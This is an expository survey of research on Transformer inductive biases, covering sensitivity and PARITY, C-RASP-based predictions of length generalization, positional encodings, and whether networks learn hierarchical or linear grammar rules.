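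The proof may apply only to very long inputs. For a network of this size, it requires N^(1/16) to exceed roughly C/(2ξ), where N is the input length and C is a constant that depends on the architecture and the range of the weights. If C were only ten times 2ξ, N would have to exceed about 10¹⁶. A better proof might lower this figure, but the current one does not predict failure at any length that experimenters have tried.

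The theorem also requires one set of weights to compute FIRST at every length, whereas Kövér and colleagues trained and tested their networks at length 100. Chiang and Cholak trained Transformers on FIRST with shorter strings and tested them at length 1,000. Accuracy was imperfect, and after training at length 10 it was barely better than chance.

The cause was that attention becomes diluted as strings get longer. If a head scores the first position 5 points above every other, that position gets 94% of the attention in a string of 10 symbols but only 13% in a string of 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string length, corrects for this. With that change, networks reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000 for every training length tested. Hahn and Rofin show that the same scaling, at least in the first layer, does not remove the difficulty of sensitive functions.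 Every string has nonzero sensitivity for both FIRST and PARITY, but only FIRST has such a simple fix.

### Fourier degree and a guarantee for simple functions

Sensitivity is closely related to a measure from Fourier analysis. With bits written as −1 and 1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and every function on bit strings is a unique weighted sum of such products. For three bits,

MAJORITY(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

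A function's degree is the number of bits in its largest product, and its sparsity is the number of products in the sum. This function has degree 3 and sparsity 4. FIRST has degree 1 and PARITY on n bits has degree n. Both have sparsity 1.

The average sensitivity is the sum, over all products, of the squared weight times the number of bits in the product. For MAJORITY on three bits this gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, the same value as counting flips. A bias against sensitive functions is therefore also a bias against functions that put much weight on large products. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues had proposed a low-degree bias in 2023, but their evidence for Transformers consisted of experiments on three functions.

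In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use degree and sparsity to guarantee good performance on new strings. They first build a Transformer by hand, in which one attention layer averages the bits in each product, an MLP turns each average into a parity, and a second attention layer adds the parities with the right weights. The MLP's output must switch between two values each time the number of ones rises by one. A higher degree means more switches within the same range, so small weight changes affect the output more. They measure sharpness here by the total curvature of the loss, which grows at most in proportion to ωD³, where ω is the sparsity and D now stands for the degree.

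They then apply PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a network's error on new data if it performs well on the training data even with random noise in its weights and those weights are not too large. For strings of length T, m training examples and noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is

σ² × [O(ωD³) + P] + 2√{(Σ²/2m) × [O(D³ + ωD log²T)/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)]}.

P corrects for how curvature changes as the noise moves the weights, Σ describes the spread of the loss across strings, and δ is the probability that the limit does not hold. More noise raises the first part and lowers the second, so Lintilhac and Shaikh choose σ to balance them.

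The guarantee assumes that the trained network fits its training data exactly, and that neither its sharpness nor the size of its weights exceeds that of the hand-built network. This is a strong assumption, and the proof does not show that ordinary training satisfies it. The trained networks did satisfy it in experiments on 20-bit strings, where their sharpness and weight size were both about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built network's. The theory also omits layer normalisation and assumes that all the products are the same size, that their weights are positive, and that there are no more products than bits.

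Lintilhac and Shaikh trained on 8,192 strings and, as the theory predicted, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree. They could not get training to converge above degree 5. For functions of degree 2 and sparsity 10, 8,192 strings were enough to give an informative upper limit on error, but only after they replaced the theoretical value of P with one measured on the hand-built network. With the theoretical value, they would need about 2 billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of different 20-bit strings. An upper limit on error also can't prove that high-degree functions are hard to learn, because the true error may be far below it.

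### Why writing out intermediate steps helps

Transformers learn PARITY much more easily when they write out intermediate steps. One way is to record the parity so far after each bit, so that 1011 produces 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the current bit, so every step has degree and sensitivity at most 2, however long the string is.

Hahn and Rofin prove a similar result for any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. If a Transformer writes down the automaton's state after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded. When they trained a Transformer to write out running parities, sharpness remained low even at lengths around 300. They suggest that the underlying limitation comes from computing everything in parallel with a fixed number of layers. Writing out the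 steps overcomes this limitation because the amount of sequential computation grows with the length of the string.

Lintilhac and Shaikh's error bound for PARITY grows exponentially with length when the model answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it writes out steps. This comparison ignores some other terms in the formula that also depend on length.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer Transformer can learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate answers. The model combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one answer remains. However, much of the solution is built into the model. The MLP already computes the parity of two bits and attention depends only on position, so training only has to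 learn which positions to combine.

### From loss landscapes to training

Sharpness and measure zero do not by themselves prove that gradient descent will fail. For example, gradient descent on (w − 1)² converges to w = 1, a single point that a random draw would never hit. Kövér and colleagues use a Bayesian view of training, in which a function with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero, but they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

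The measure-zero result also concerns all long lengths at once. At any one length, if the constant in layer normalisation is positive, small changes to the weights have small effects on the output. If a setting of the weights computes PARITY with some margin, nearby settings compute it too, and together they fill a region of positive volume. This fits the successful runs at length 25.

Learning can also be hard when the loss landscape looks easy. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs up a tree. It proves that, for a broad class of solutions, no false minima prevent training from reaching PARITY. Even so, gradient descent cannot learn parities in general in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits.

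Kim and Suzuki explain why parities are hard to learn from final answers alone. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, and there are exponentially many subsets, so the gradient hardly depends on which parity is the target. Small errors in the gradient hide this slight dependence. The argument covers any differentiable model whose gradients are not extremely large, not just Transformers. But it concerns a randomly chosen parity, so an architecture may still favour a particular one, as recurrent networks favour the parity of all the bits.

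Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with added noise fails to teach a network with one hidden layer any fixed parity of more than a few bits. Part of PARITY's difficulty therefore comes from gradient-based learning in general. Transformers also lack the bias that lets recurrent networks overcome this difficulty.

Proofs about training depend heavily on their assumptions. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that gradient descent fails to learn MAJORITY in the setting it analyses, yet Transformers learn it in practice. The sharpness theorem is limited to Transformers that can attend to the whole string and give a single answer, while language models mask later tokens and predict long sequences. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether masking changes the result.

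Experiments suggest that the course of training matters too. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that a simplicity bias helps Transformers learn sparse parities from noisy data, but that the same bias often stops them from learning complex features when a simpler shortcut is available. The paper suggests that attention finds the relevant bits quickly when the gradient signal is strong relative to the noise, and that more varied data weakens this signal. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring the gradients in those experiments.

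## Predicting which tasks a Transformer can extend to longer inputs

Training on strings of up to 50 symbols does not determine what a Transformer will do with a string of 51. Length generalization, or correct performance on inputs longer than any in training, therefore tests which rules Transformers tend to learn. Transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks but not on others that look just as easy. Researchers can now predict many of these outcomes before training a model.

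### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match how a Transformer computes. One kind of operation changes each element of a sequence separately, as an MLP does. Another compares keys with queries to select earlier positions, then averages the values at those positions, as an attention head does. A program is a fixed list of these operations without loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers.

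Transformers can represent some RASP programs that are hard for them to learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a restricted version called RASP-L. Its variables are small integers, and a program can do little with positions except compare their order or step to the next or previous one. For example, a program cannot halve a position number, because position vectors that support halving on strings of 20 symbols may not support it on strings of 50.

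One conjecture is that a Transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single Transformer must be able to perform the task at every length, the task must have a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture assumes a simplicity bias, in which Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

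The conjecture makes different predictions for two versions of string copying. If all the symbols differ, an induction head is enough, because only one symbol follows the current one. In "a b a a b", however, a is followed twice by b and once by a, so the model has to keep track of its exact place, which takes arithmetic on positions. Models that Zhou and colleagues trained on up to 40 distinct symbols copied 50 perfectly, but models trained on strings built from only two different symbols did not generalize to longer strings. Models trained to count from one number to another generalized almost perfectly from 50 output tokens to 100. On addition and PARITY, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

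The team also changed the format of a task to shorten its RASP-L program. For addition, they wrote the answer with its last digit first and labelled matching digits with the same marker. Most runs trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the markers but the usual digit order, no run generalized to these long carries until the team added more of them to the training data. For PARITY, a scratchpad of intermediate results had a similar effect. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a natural-looking scratchpad with no short RASP-L program made performance worse. These interventions are better evidence than the original list of successes and failures, because the conjecture predicted the direction of each change.

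The variety of the training data also mattered, as models trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all. This may help explain why two sets of experiments on sorting, which has a one-line RASP-L program, gave different results. Models in these experiments could sort longer lists than they were trained on, but those of Gatmiry and colleagues, trained on lists of exactly 16 integers, could do so only from some starting weights.

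*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a task is easy to learn just because a short program solves it. A small Transformer might happen to find a short program, but a large one with random weights probably starts by mixing many computations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to make predictions and do not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. The conjecture was also hard to apply because nobody had fully formalized RASP-L, so failing to find a short program did not prove that none existed.

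### Programs that count

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, has a precise enough definition for such proofs. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. A program for MAJORITY needs two counts and a comparison:

```
ones(i)   := number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1
zeros(i)  := number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0
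answer(i) := zeros(i) < ones(i)
```

The program's output is its value at the last position. On 10110, the running count of ones is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the running count of zeros is 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The final count of zeros is less than the final count of ones (2 < 3), so the output is true. In a Transformer, a head that attends equally to all positions can compute the fractions of ones and zeros, and comparing these fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts at any length.

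A program can also use one count to compute another. To check that brackets match, it tests whether the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, then counts the positions at which more brackets had closed than opened and tests whether that count is zero.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added two kinds of positional information to C-RASP. Periodic conditions test, for example, whether a position is even. Local conditions test whether one position is a fixed short distance before another. The paper then proved which of several well-known tasks have programs in this extended version of C-RASP.

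| Task | C-RASP program |
|---|---|
| MAJORITY | yes |
| Matching brackets of one type | yes |
| Deciding whether a string of a's has even length | only with periodic positions |
| Copying distinct symbols | yes, with local positions |
| PARITY | none |
| Flip-flop | none |
| Copying strings with repeated symbols | none |
| Adding numbers of any length | none |

A program built from comparisons of counts cannot compute PARITY on inputs of every length. As the number of ones rises and the number of zeros stays fixed, the result of a comparison such as "more ones than zeros" or "at least seven ones" switches at most once, while PARITY's answer switches with every added one. A fixed program contains a fixed number of comparisons, so on long enough inputs their results switch too few times to match PARITY. Huang and colleagues prove that nested counts and positional conditions do not remove this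 limit. Periodic positions can be used to check whether the whole string has even length, but not whether the number of ones is even, because the ones can be anywhere.

The flip-flop language describes a memory that holds one value. The symbols a and b each write a value, and e leaves the memory unchanged. A string belongs to the language if it contains a b and only e's follow the last b, so that b is the value still stored. The strings "a b e" and "b a e" contain the same symbols in a different order, and only the first belongs. Nested counts can recover some information about order, such as whether any a came after a b, but they cannot identify the most recent write in a long string where a and b keep recurring. A machine needs only two states to track the last write. Transformers can also represent this computation, so limited expressivity does not explain why they have trouble learning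 it.

### An idealized learner

To connect C-RASP with learning, Huang and colleagues analysed Transformers with absolute positional encodings, in which each position has its own learned vector. A longer context then requires more parameters, so no single network covers every length. They therefore defined a Limit Transformer, a purely theoretical model that accepts inputs of any length. It stores its parameters at a fixed precision and can add a term φ(j, i) to the attention from position i to position j. The theory requires the positional encodings to repeat after a fixed number of positions, and φ to depend only on the distance between i and j and be zero beyond some maximum distance. Every C-RASP program with periodic and local conditions translates into a Limit Transformer of this kind.

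For each n, the idealized learner considers Transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols. It keeps those that match the target function on every input of length n/2 or less, then selects one whose regulariser is within 1/n of the lowest possible value. The regulariser is a penalty on complexity that adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the term

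Σ |p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|²,

where the sum runs over all layers, heads and positions j. K and Q are a head's key and query matrices, and p₁ and pⱼ are position vectors. This term discourages attention between distant positions that never occurred together in training. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues show that standard initialization tends to keep the term bounded in wide networks.

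Their main theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. A periodic and local Limit Transformer computes the target function at every length.
2. The regulariser stays bounded as n grows, and beyond some length N₀ every selected network is correct on all inputs up to length n.

The first condition implies the second because a bounded regulariser leaves only finitely many algorithms for the learner to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training data include that length. After finitely many lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

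The same framework explains why copying is hard. Huang and colleagues split an input of 2N symbols in half and prove that a periodic and local Limit Transformer can compute everything in the second half from a summary of the first half containing only C log N bits, where C does not depend on N. The summary consists essentially of totals and averages. When N is large, the summary is too small to hold an arbitrary string of N bits, so no such Limit Transformer can copy every string.

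The theorem guarantees success on tasks inside the class, but only for this learner, which fits every possible short input perfectly. It does not show that gradient descent finds the same solutions. On tasks outside the class, the learner could still generalize from length n/2 to n by selecting ever more complex networks. Huang and colleagues can rule this out only by letting the test length grow arbitrarily faster than the training length. The evidence that ordinary Transformers fail at two or three times the training length comes from experiments.

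### Tests on formal languages

Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and measured accuracy at lengths 101 to 150, counting a sequence as correct only if every output was. On eight algorithmic tasks, including copying, addition and variants of MAJORITY, the models generalized where a C-RASP program existed and failed where it did not. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. Thirteen have C-RASP programs and four provably have none, and the results again matched the predictions. LSTMs do well on all 17, so the four failures reflect a bias of Transformers rather than the difficulty of the languages. Huang and colleagues chose settings such as network size partly by performance at lengths up to 100, so the results from length 101 upwards are the fairer test.

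The theory also predicts how many layers a task needs. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that C-RASP programs with k levels of nested counting are equivalent to Transformers with k layers that have no positional encodings and round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. They tested Transformers on strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aaabbaab", which has four blocks. Their theorem implies that recognizing strings with exactly k + 2 blocks takes at least k layers.

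| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Accuracy rises at the predicted depth in every row, but the ten-layer networks reached only 62% on a task they can represent perfectly, so training becomes an obstacle at that depth.

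Until 2026, researchers had to write a program or proof by hand to show whether a new regular language was in C-RASP. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that decides this for any regular language. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic description of how strings act on the states of its minimal automaton. The regular languages in C-RASP are those that can be built from bracket languages with limited nesting depth, using a standard way of chaining automata together.

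Their leading example is a pair of similar-looking languages. Strings in the first consist of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and strings in the second consist of "ab" and "aabb". C-RASP can express only the first, and trained Transformers extend only the first to longer strings. If each a is a step up and each b is a step down, a string traces a path that starts at 0. In the first language, every descent to −1 must continue to −2 exactly once before the path returns to 0. A C-RASP program can check this by counting whether the numbers of descents to −1 and −2 match at each return. In the second language, "ab" climbs to 1 and "aabb" climbs to 2. The same kind of count fails here because the valid string "aabbaabb" and the invalid string "abaababb" both climb to 1 twice and to 2 twice.

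The team tested 125 regular languages on small models without positional encodings. The models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, were tested on strings of up to 500, and had to give the machine's state after each symbol. For languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training lengths. For the others, it collapsed, usually soon after 50 symbols.

How the runs were selected affects what these results show about Transformers' tendencies. For each language, the researchers chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random initializations until five runs were perfect at the training lengths. Their main plots show the best of the five. This selection strengthens the negative results, since even the most favourable run failed. The successes show that training can find a general solution, but the best run is weak evidence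 of how often it does. The researchers separately report averages over the runs that fit the training lengths, which are better evidence of this frequency but exclude every run that failed to fit them.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. With enough steps, a Transformer can in principle carry out any computation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this is no longer true when the model must also generalize to longer inputs. If the vocabulary is finite and a C-RASP program with periodic and local positions can generate every step, the problem lies in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. Standard Transformers without a chain of thought are already limited to this class.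 Evaluating nested logical formulas and tracking five objects through a series of swaps probably lie outside TC⁰, so the theory does not guarantee length generalization on these tasks.

A Transformer that simulates a computer faces two obstacles already discussed. It has to find a given memory cell again, as in copying, and then find the latest value written there, as in the flip-flop task. Kraus and colleagues remove the first obstacle by giving each cell its own "signpost" token, which requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem. To remove the second, they have the model record a cell only when its value changes, writing both the old value and the new one. If a cell can hold only 0 or 1, its changes must alternate, so the model can find the current value by comparing the number of changes in each direction. With both techniques, Transformers can learn any computation in a way that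 extends to longer inputs, though this result again assumes an idealized learner.

PARITY is in TC⁰ and needs only a suitable format to extend to longer inputs. In the team's chain, the model alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more label than there are ones in the input. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last label is the answer. At each step, the model compares the number of labels with the number of ones and checks the previous label. If it instead records the parity after each bit, it has to find the next bit of the input at every step, which requires keeping track of position.

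For 25-million-parameter models trained on lengths up to 30, the counting format for PARITY worked up to length 60, while a conventional chain of thought failed. On the task of tracking five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved performance further. These results come from the three best seeds, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs.

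### How positional encodings change the predictions

Without positional encodings, a Transformer gets information about order only from its attention mask, and the tasks it is predicted to extend to longer inputs are those expressible in C-RASP without positional conditions. Learned absolute encodings add the periodic and local conditions, which make the even-length task expressible. This prediction assumes that training updates every position vector. Huang and colleagues ensured this by starting each input at a random position in a longer context.

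In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single attention head to copy the second-to-last token in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned absolute position encodings, accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% beyond length 16, close to the 5% expected from guessing. The vectors for later positions had never received a gradient, so they contained no information about the task.

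With rotary encodings (RoPE), which most current language models use, accuracy was still 83% at length 48. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If R_n is the rotation at position n, the score between a query at n and a key at t depends on

R_nᵀR_t = R_{t−n},

and hence only on the distance between them. A rule such as "attend one token back" therefore applies unchanged at every length. The remaining errors came from the dilution of attention in longer contexts.

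ALiBi, another relative encoding, lowers attention steadily with distance. A model using it scored about 97% on the same task but only 11% to 13% when the target was two tokens back, because a preference for near tokens cannot single out the second nearest. So an encoding can let a model apply a rule at any length and still make some other rules impossible to learn.

C-RASP predicts the failures of Transformers with RoPE better than their successes. Programs with periodic and local conditions can express what Transformers with RoPE or ALiBi compute, so Kraus and colleagues expect these models to fail on tasks outside that class as well. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) found that models with RoPE also fail on some tasks inside it. The angles in conventional RoPE never repeat exactly, so they do not supply periodic conditions, and in practice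 the encoding acts as a bias towards nearby tokens. None of the seven standard variants they trained generalized on even-length strings or on repetitions of "ab", although C-RASP can recognize the latter without any positional information. When they chose angles that do repeat, models generalized on languages that depend on periodic positions. Models with conventional RoPE usually did better than models with no positional encoding on a task about the previous symbol, but worse on tasks that required access to distant symbols.

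### What a prediction requires

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length N₀ exists but does not give its value. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size of a program. Programs with just two levels of counting can encode polynomial equations, so such an algorithm could decide whether these equations have whole-number solutions, which no algorithm can do in general.

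Bounds do exist for Transformers that round every number, including those inside attention. Such networks cannot compare unlimited counts, so MAJORITY is beyond them at large lengths. For these networks, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analyse a learner that draws random weights until a draw fits the data, which amounts to Bayesian updating on the prior over functions. With N random training strings of up to K symbols, its error on longer strings is at most

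constant / (N × a(K)).

Here a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each succeeding with probability 1 divided by the number of symbols in the alphabet. C is a length such that two networks of the given sizes must agree on all strings if they agree on all strings up to that length. With two symbols and C = 15, a(K) is 1 in 32,768 at K = 15 and 0.57 at K = 30, so doubling the length of the strings reduces the number of strings required by a factor of almost 19,000. The team's experiments on one language confirmed that lengthening the training strings can help far more than adding more of them. Realistic values of C are much larger than 15, since any valid bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of values that the network's arithmetic can represent.

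The predictions also depend on the architecture. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. PARITY, copying and addition can all be solved by repeating one RASP-L program, and on such tasks the looped models generalized to longer inputs much better than standard Transformers. The researchers trained the looped models on final answers and the required number of repetitions, without intermediate steps.

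Unlike most methods for studying inductive biases, this one makes predictions that can be tested. A researcher can classify a task on paper, then train a model and check. The researcher must first define the task exactly, including its input format, since adding markers or reversing digits can change the answer. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond artificial languages and studies when a Transformer can learn to check long plans, such as a robot's instructions for adding coloured balls to a bag and removing them. If every action must change what is in the bag, counting additions and removals is enough, and the theory predicts success. If the robot may "remove" a ball that is not there, the model has to find the last relevant action, which is the flip-flop problem, and the theory predicts failure. Experiments on several planning domains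 supported these predictions. Nobody has a comparable definition of writing a faithful summary or giving sound advice, so C-RASP makes no prediction for such tasks.

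## Training on ambiguous grammar data and seeing which rule is learned

Test inputs can also differ from the training data in structure rather than length. English grammar is useful for such tests because rules about word order and rules about sentence structure often agree on simple sentences but differ on more complex ones. As in the example of copying the first or the most frequent letter, researchers train a network only on cases where both rules agree, then test it on cases where they differ to see which rule it learned.

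### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "my walrus does move" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the speaker has to choose which one to move. A linear rule would move the first one. English follows a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

| | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
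| Statement | my walrus does move the dogs that do wait | the newts who don't fly do see my yak |
| Linear rule | does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | don't the newts who fly do see my yak? |
| Hierarchical rule | does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

Both statements contain a relative clause, which describes a noun. In the training example, "that do wait" comes after the main verb, so the first auxiliary is also the main one. In the test example, "who don't fly" is part of the subject, so "don't" comes before the main auxiliary. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "don't", which produces an ungrammatical question. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that follows the whole subject, "the newts who don't fly", so it moves "do".

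The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like the one in the test example but learn the hierarchical rule anyway, so they must have an innate bias towards it. Others dispute how rare such questions are. An experimenter can exclude them entirely from a neural network's training data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, using sentences from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. Sentences with a relative clause in the subject appeared in the copying examples but never in the question examples, so the network had seen their structure but not how to turn them into questions.

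The team scored only the first word of each test question because most networks made small errors later in the question, such as swapping similar words. The two auxiliaries in a test sentence always differ, so a network that follows the linear rule scores 0% and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

### Why one task is not enough

A network might choose the right auxiliary for a reason specific to this task, such as which short word sequences are common in the training questions. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, tense reinflection, where a general hierarchical bias should also appear. In this task, the network changes a sentence from the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yak swam" becomes "my zebra by the yak swims" whether the verb agrees with its subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the most recent noun (the linear rule), because both nouns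 are singular. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims" and the linear rule gives "swim".

The team trained nine kinds of recurrent network 100 times each, covering every combination of three recurrent units with two types of attention or no attention. Two of the nine tended to follow the hierarchical rule for questions, with median scores of 78% and 64%. None of the nine had a median above 4% on tense reinflection, so the success on questions did not come from a general hierarchical bias.

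Only one design passed both tests, with median scores of 99% and 94%. Its computations followed each sentence's correct parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases. The trees did not force this result, because the same design learned the linear rule perfectly when the training questions required it. When the experimenters instead gave it trees that always branched to the right, its scores fell to 5% and 7%, so the bias depended on their supplying the correct trees.

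### Transformers and the training objective

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, tested three-layer Transformers on the same tasks. The Transformers' median score on test questions over ten runs was 0.03%, below that of every recurrent network in the comparison, and scores hardly varied between runs. The Transformers also followed the linear rule on tense reinflection and on two further tasks. One was to negate sentences such as "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", where they put "not" after the first "will" instead of the second, which is in the main clause. The other was to work out whom "himself" refers to in sentences such as "the boy by the king sees himself", where they usually chose the king instead of the boy.

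Two years later, much longer training gave the opposite result. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers for 300,000 steps, far beyond the point where they answered familiar kinds of sentence perfectly. Earlier experimenters had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences leveled off. At that point, the average test score was below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense reinflection. By the end, the averages were almost 90% and almost 80%. Murty and colleagues call this late improvement structural grokking. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, but networks with very few or very many layers rarely did.

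The two studies differed in training objective as well as training time. Petty and Frank penalized errors only in the output sentence, whereas the later networks were language models that had to predict every word, including those of the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, training networks for a long time with each objective. Only language modelling produced high hierarchical scores on every task. It averaged about 76% on both English questions and tense reinflection, and some runs reached 100%. The other objectives often failed, so long training is not enough by itself.

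The closest comparison keeps the network and its mask the same but ignores errors on the input sentence. On English questions, the best setting of this version averaged 60%, and three of its five runs were perfect. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, this version sometimes did as well as full language modelling. Predicting the input therefore makes hierarchical behaviour more reliable but is not always necessary. The effect is not limited to Transformers. Ahuja and colleagues found that a recurrent network also formed questions hierarchically when trained as a language model, but not when trained only on outputs.

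### Both rules in one network

A network that changes from linear to hierarchical behaviour may still contain the linear rule. To look for both rules in one network, Ahuja and colleagues added a switch to every attention head. They froze the trained weights and trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on. One search rewarded hierarchical answers on 100 test sentences. Another rewarded correct answers on the training data and penalized hierarchical answers on those same test sentences.

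After 15,000 training steps, one network scored 30% on test questions. The first search found a set of attention heads that scored 100% without the others, as the hierarchical rule would. The second found a set that scored 0% on test questions but stayed perfect on familiar ones, as the linear rule would. The linear set could first be found at about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical set at about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both sets remained for the rest of training, even as the full network became more hierarchical. When the team added 10,000 training questions that only the hierarchical rule fits, searches with 128 different settings found no linear set. The ambiguity of the data therefore seems to keep the linear rule in the network.

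The same searches did no better than chance on untrained networks, so they cannot extract either rule from arbitrary weights. However, a search that uses the test answers might combine parts that the trained network does not normally use together. Both searches failed on average in networks with one head per layer, although these networks scored about 70% on test questions. Therefore, competition between two sets of heads may not explain every Transformer that generalizes hierarchically.

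### Comparing the simplicity of whole grammars

A preference for the hierarchical rule needs explaining because "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the relevant comparison is between grammars for whole sentences, because a language model has to predict every word. They ranked grammars by posterior probability, which combines a prior with a likelihood. The prior is lower for a grammar with more symbols and rules. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar generates the sentence types in the data, where a type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".

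For a simple verb agreement task, they wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear one. The hierarchical grammar builds sentences out of phrases, while the linear grammar builds them word by word and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. They also added two extremes, a list of every sentence type in the data and a grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other. One dataset contained 120 sentence types and the other 12. The table gives logarithms of the probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

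| Grammar | Prior (120 types) | Likelihood (120 types) | Posterior (120 types) | Posterior (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the hierarchical grammar, by 23, but its prior is worse by 252. It needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar. A hierarchical grammar can define a relative clause once and use it in both subjects and objects, while a linear grammar must define it separately for each. With only 12 types, the data have too little structure for either grammar's better fit to make up for its worse prior, so the grammar that allows any order scores best.

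Transformers behaved accordingly when trained on 50,000 sentences from each dataset. Those trained on 120 types chose the hierarchically correct verb almost every time, while those trained on 12 types chose it about half the time, showing no preference. The ranking of the grammars also held under all 49 versions of the prior that the team tried. Still, two datasets are a small basis for a correlation, and agreement with an ideal Bayesian learner does not show that a Transformer represents a grammar internally. Simplicity here is measured by the size of a grammar, which is different from the low sensitivity found in the experiments on bit strings.

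### How the other sentences tip the balance

The questions in the training data are ambiguous, but the copying examples can favour one rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed only the copying examples and trained language models from 50 seeds on each dataset. They compared centre-embedded sentences, in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb ("the newts who don't fly do see my yak"), with right-branching sentences, in which the extra clause comes at the end.

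All 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded sentences, but the models strongly favoured it when all the copying examples were centre-embedded. The copying examples don't show how to form a question. But to predict the verb after an embedded clause, a language model has to connect it with a noun whose distance from it varies, and patterns among neighbouring words don't predict it well. Qin and colleagues argue that this leads the model to track sentence structure, which it then also uses to form questions.

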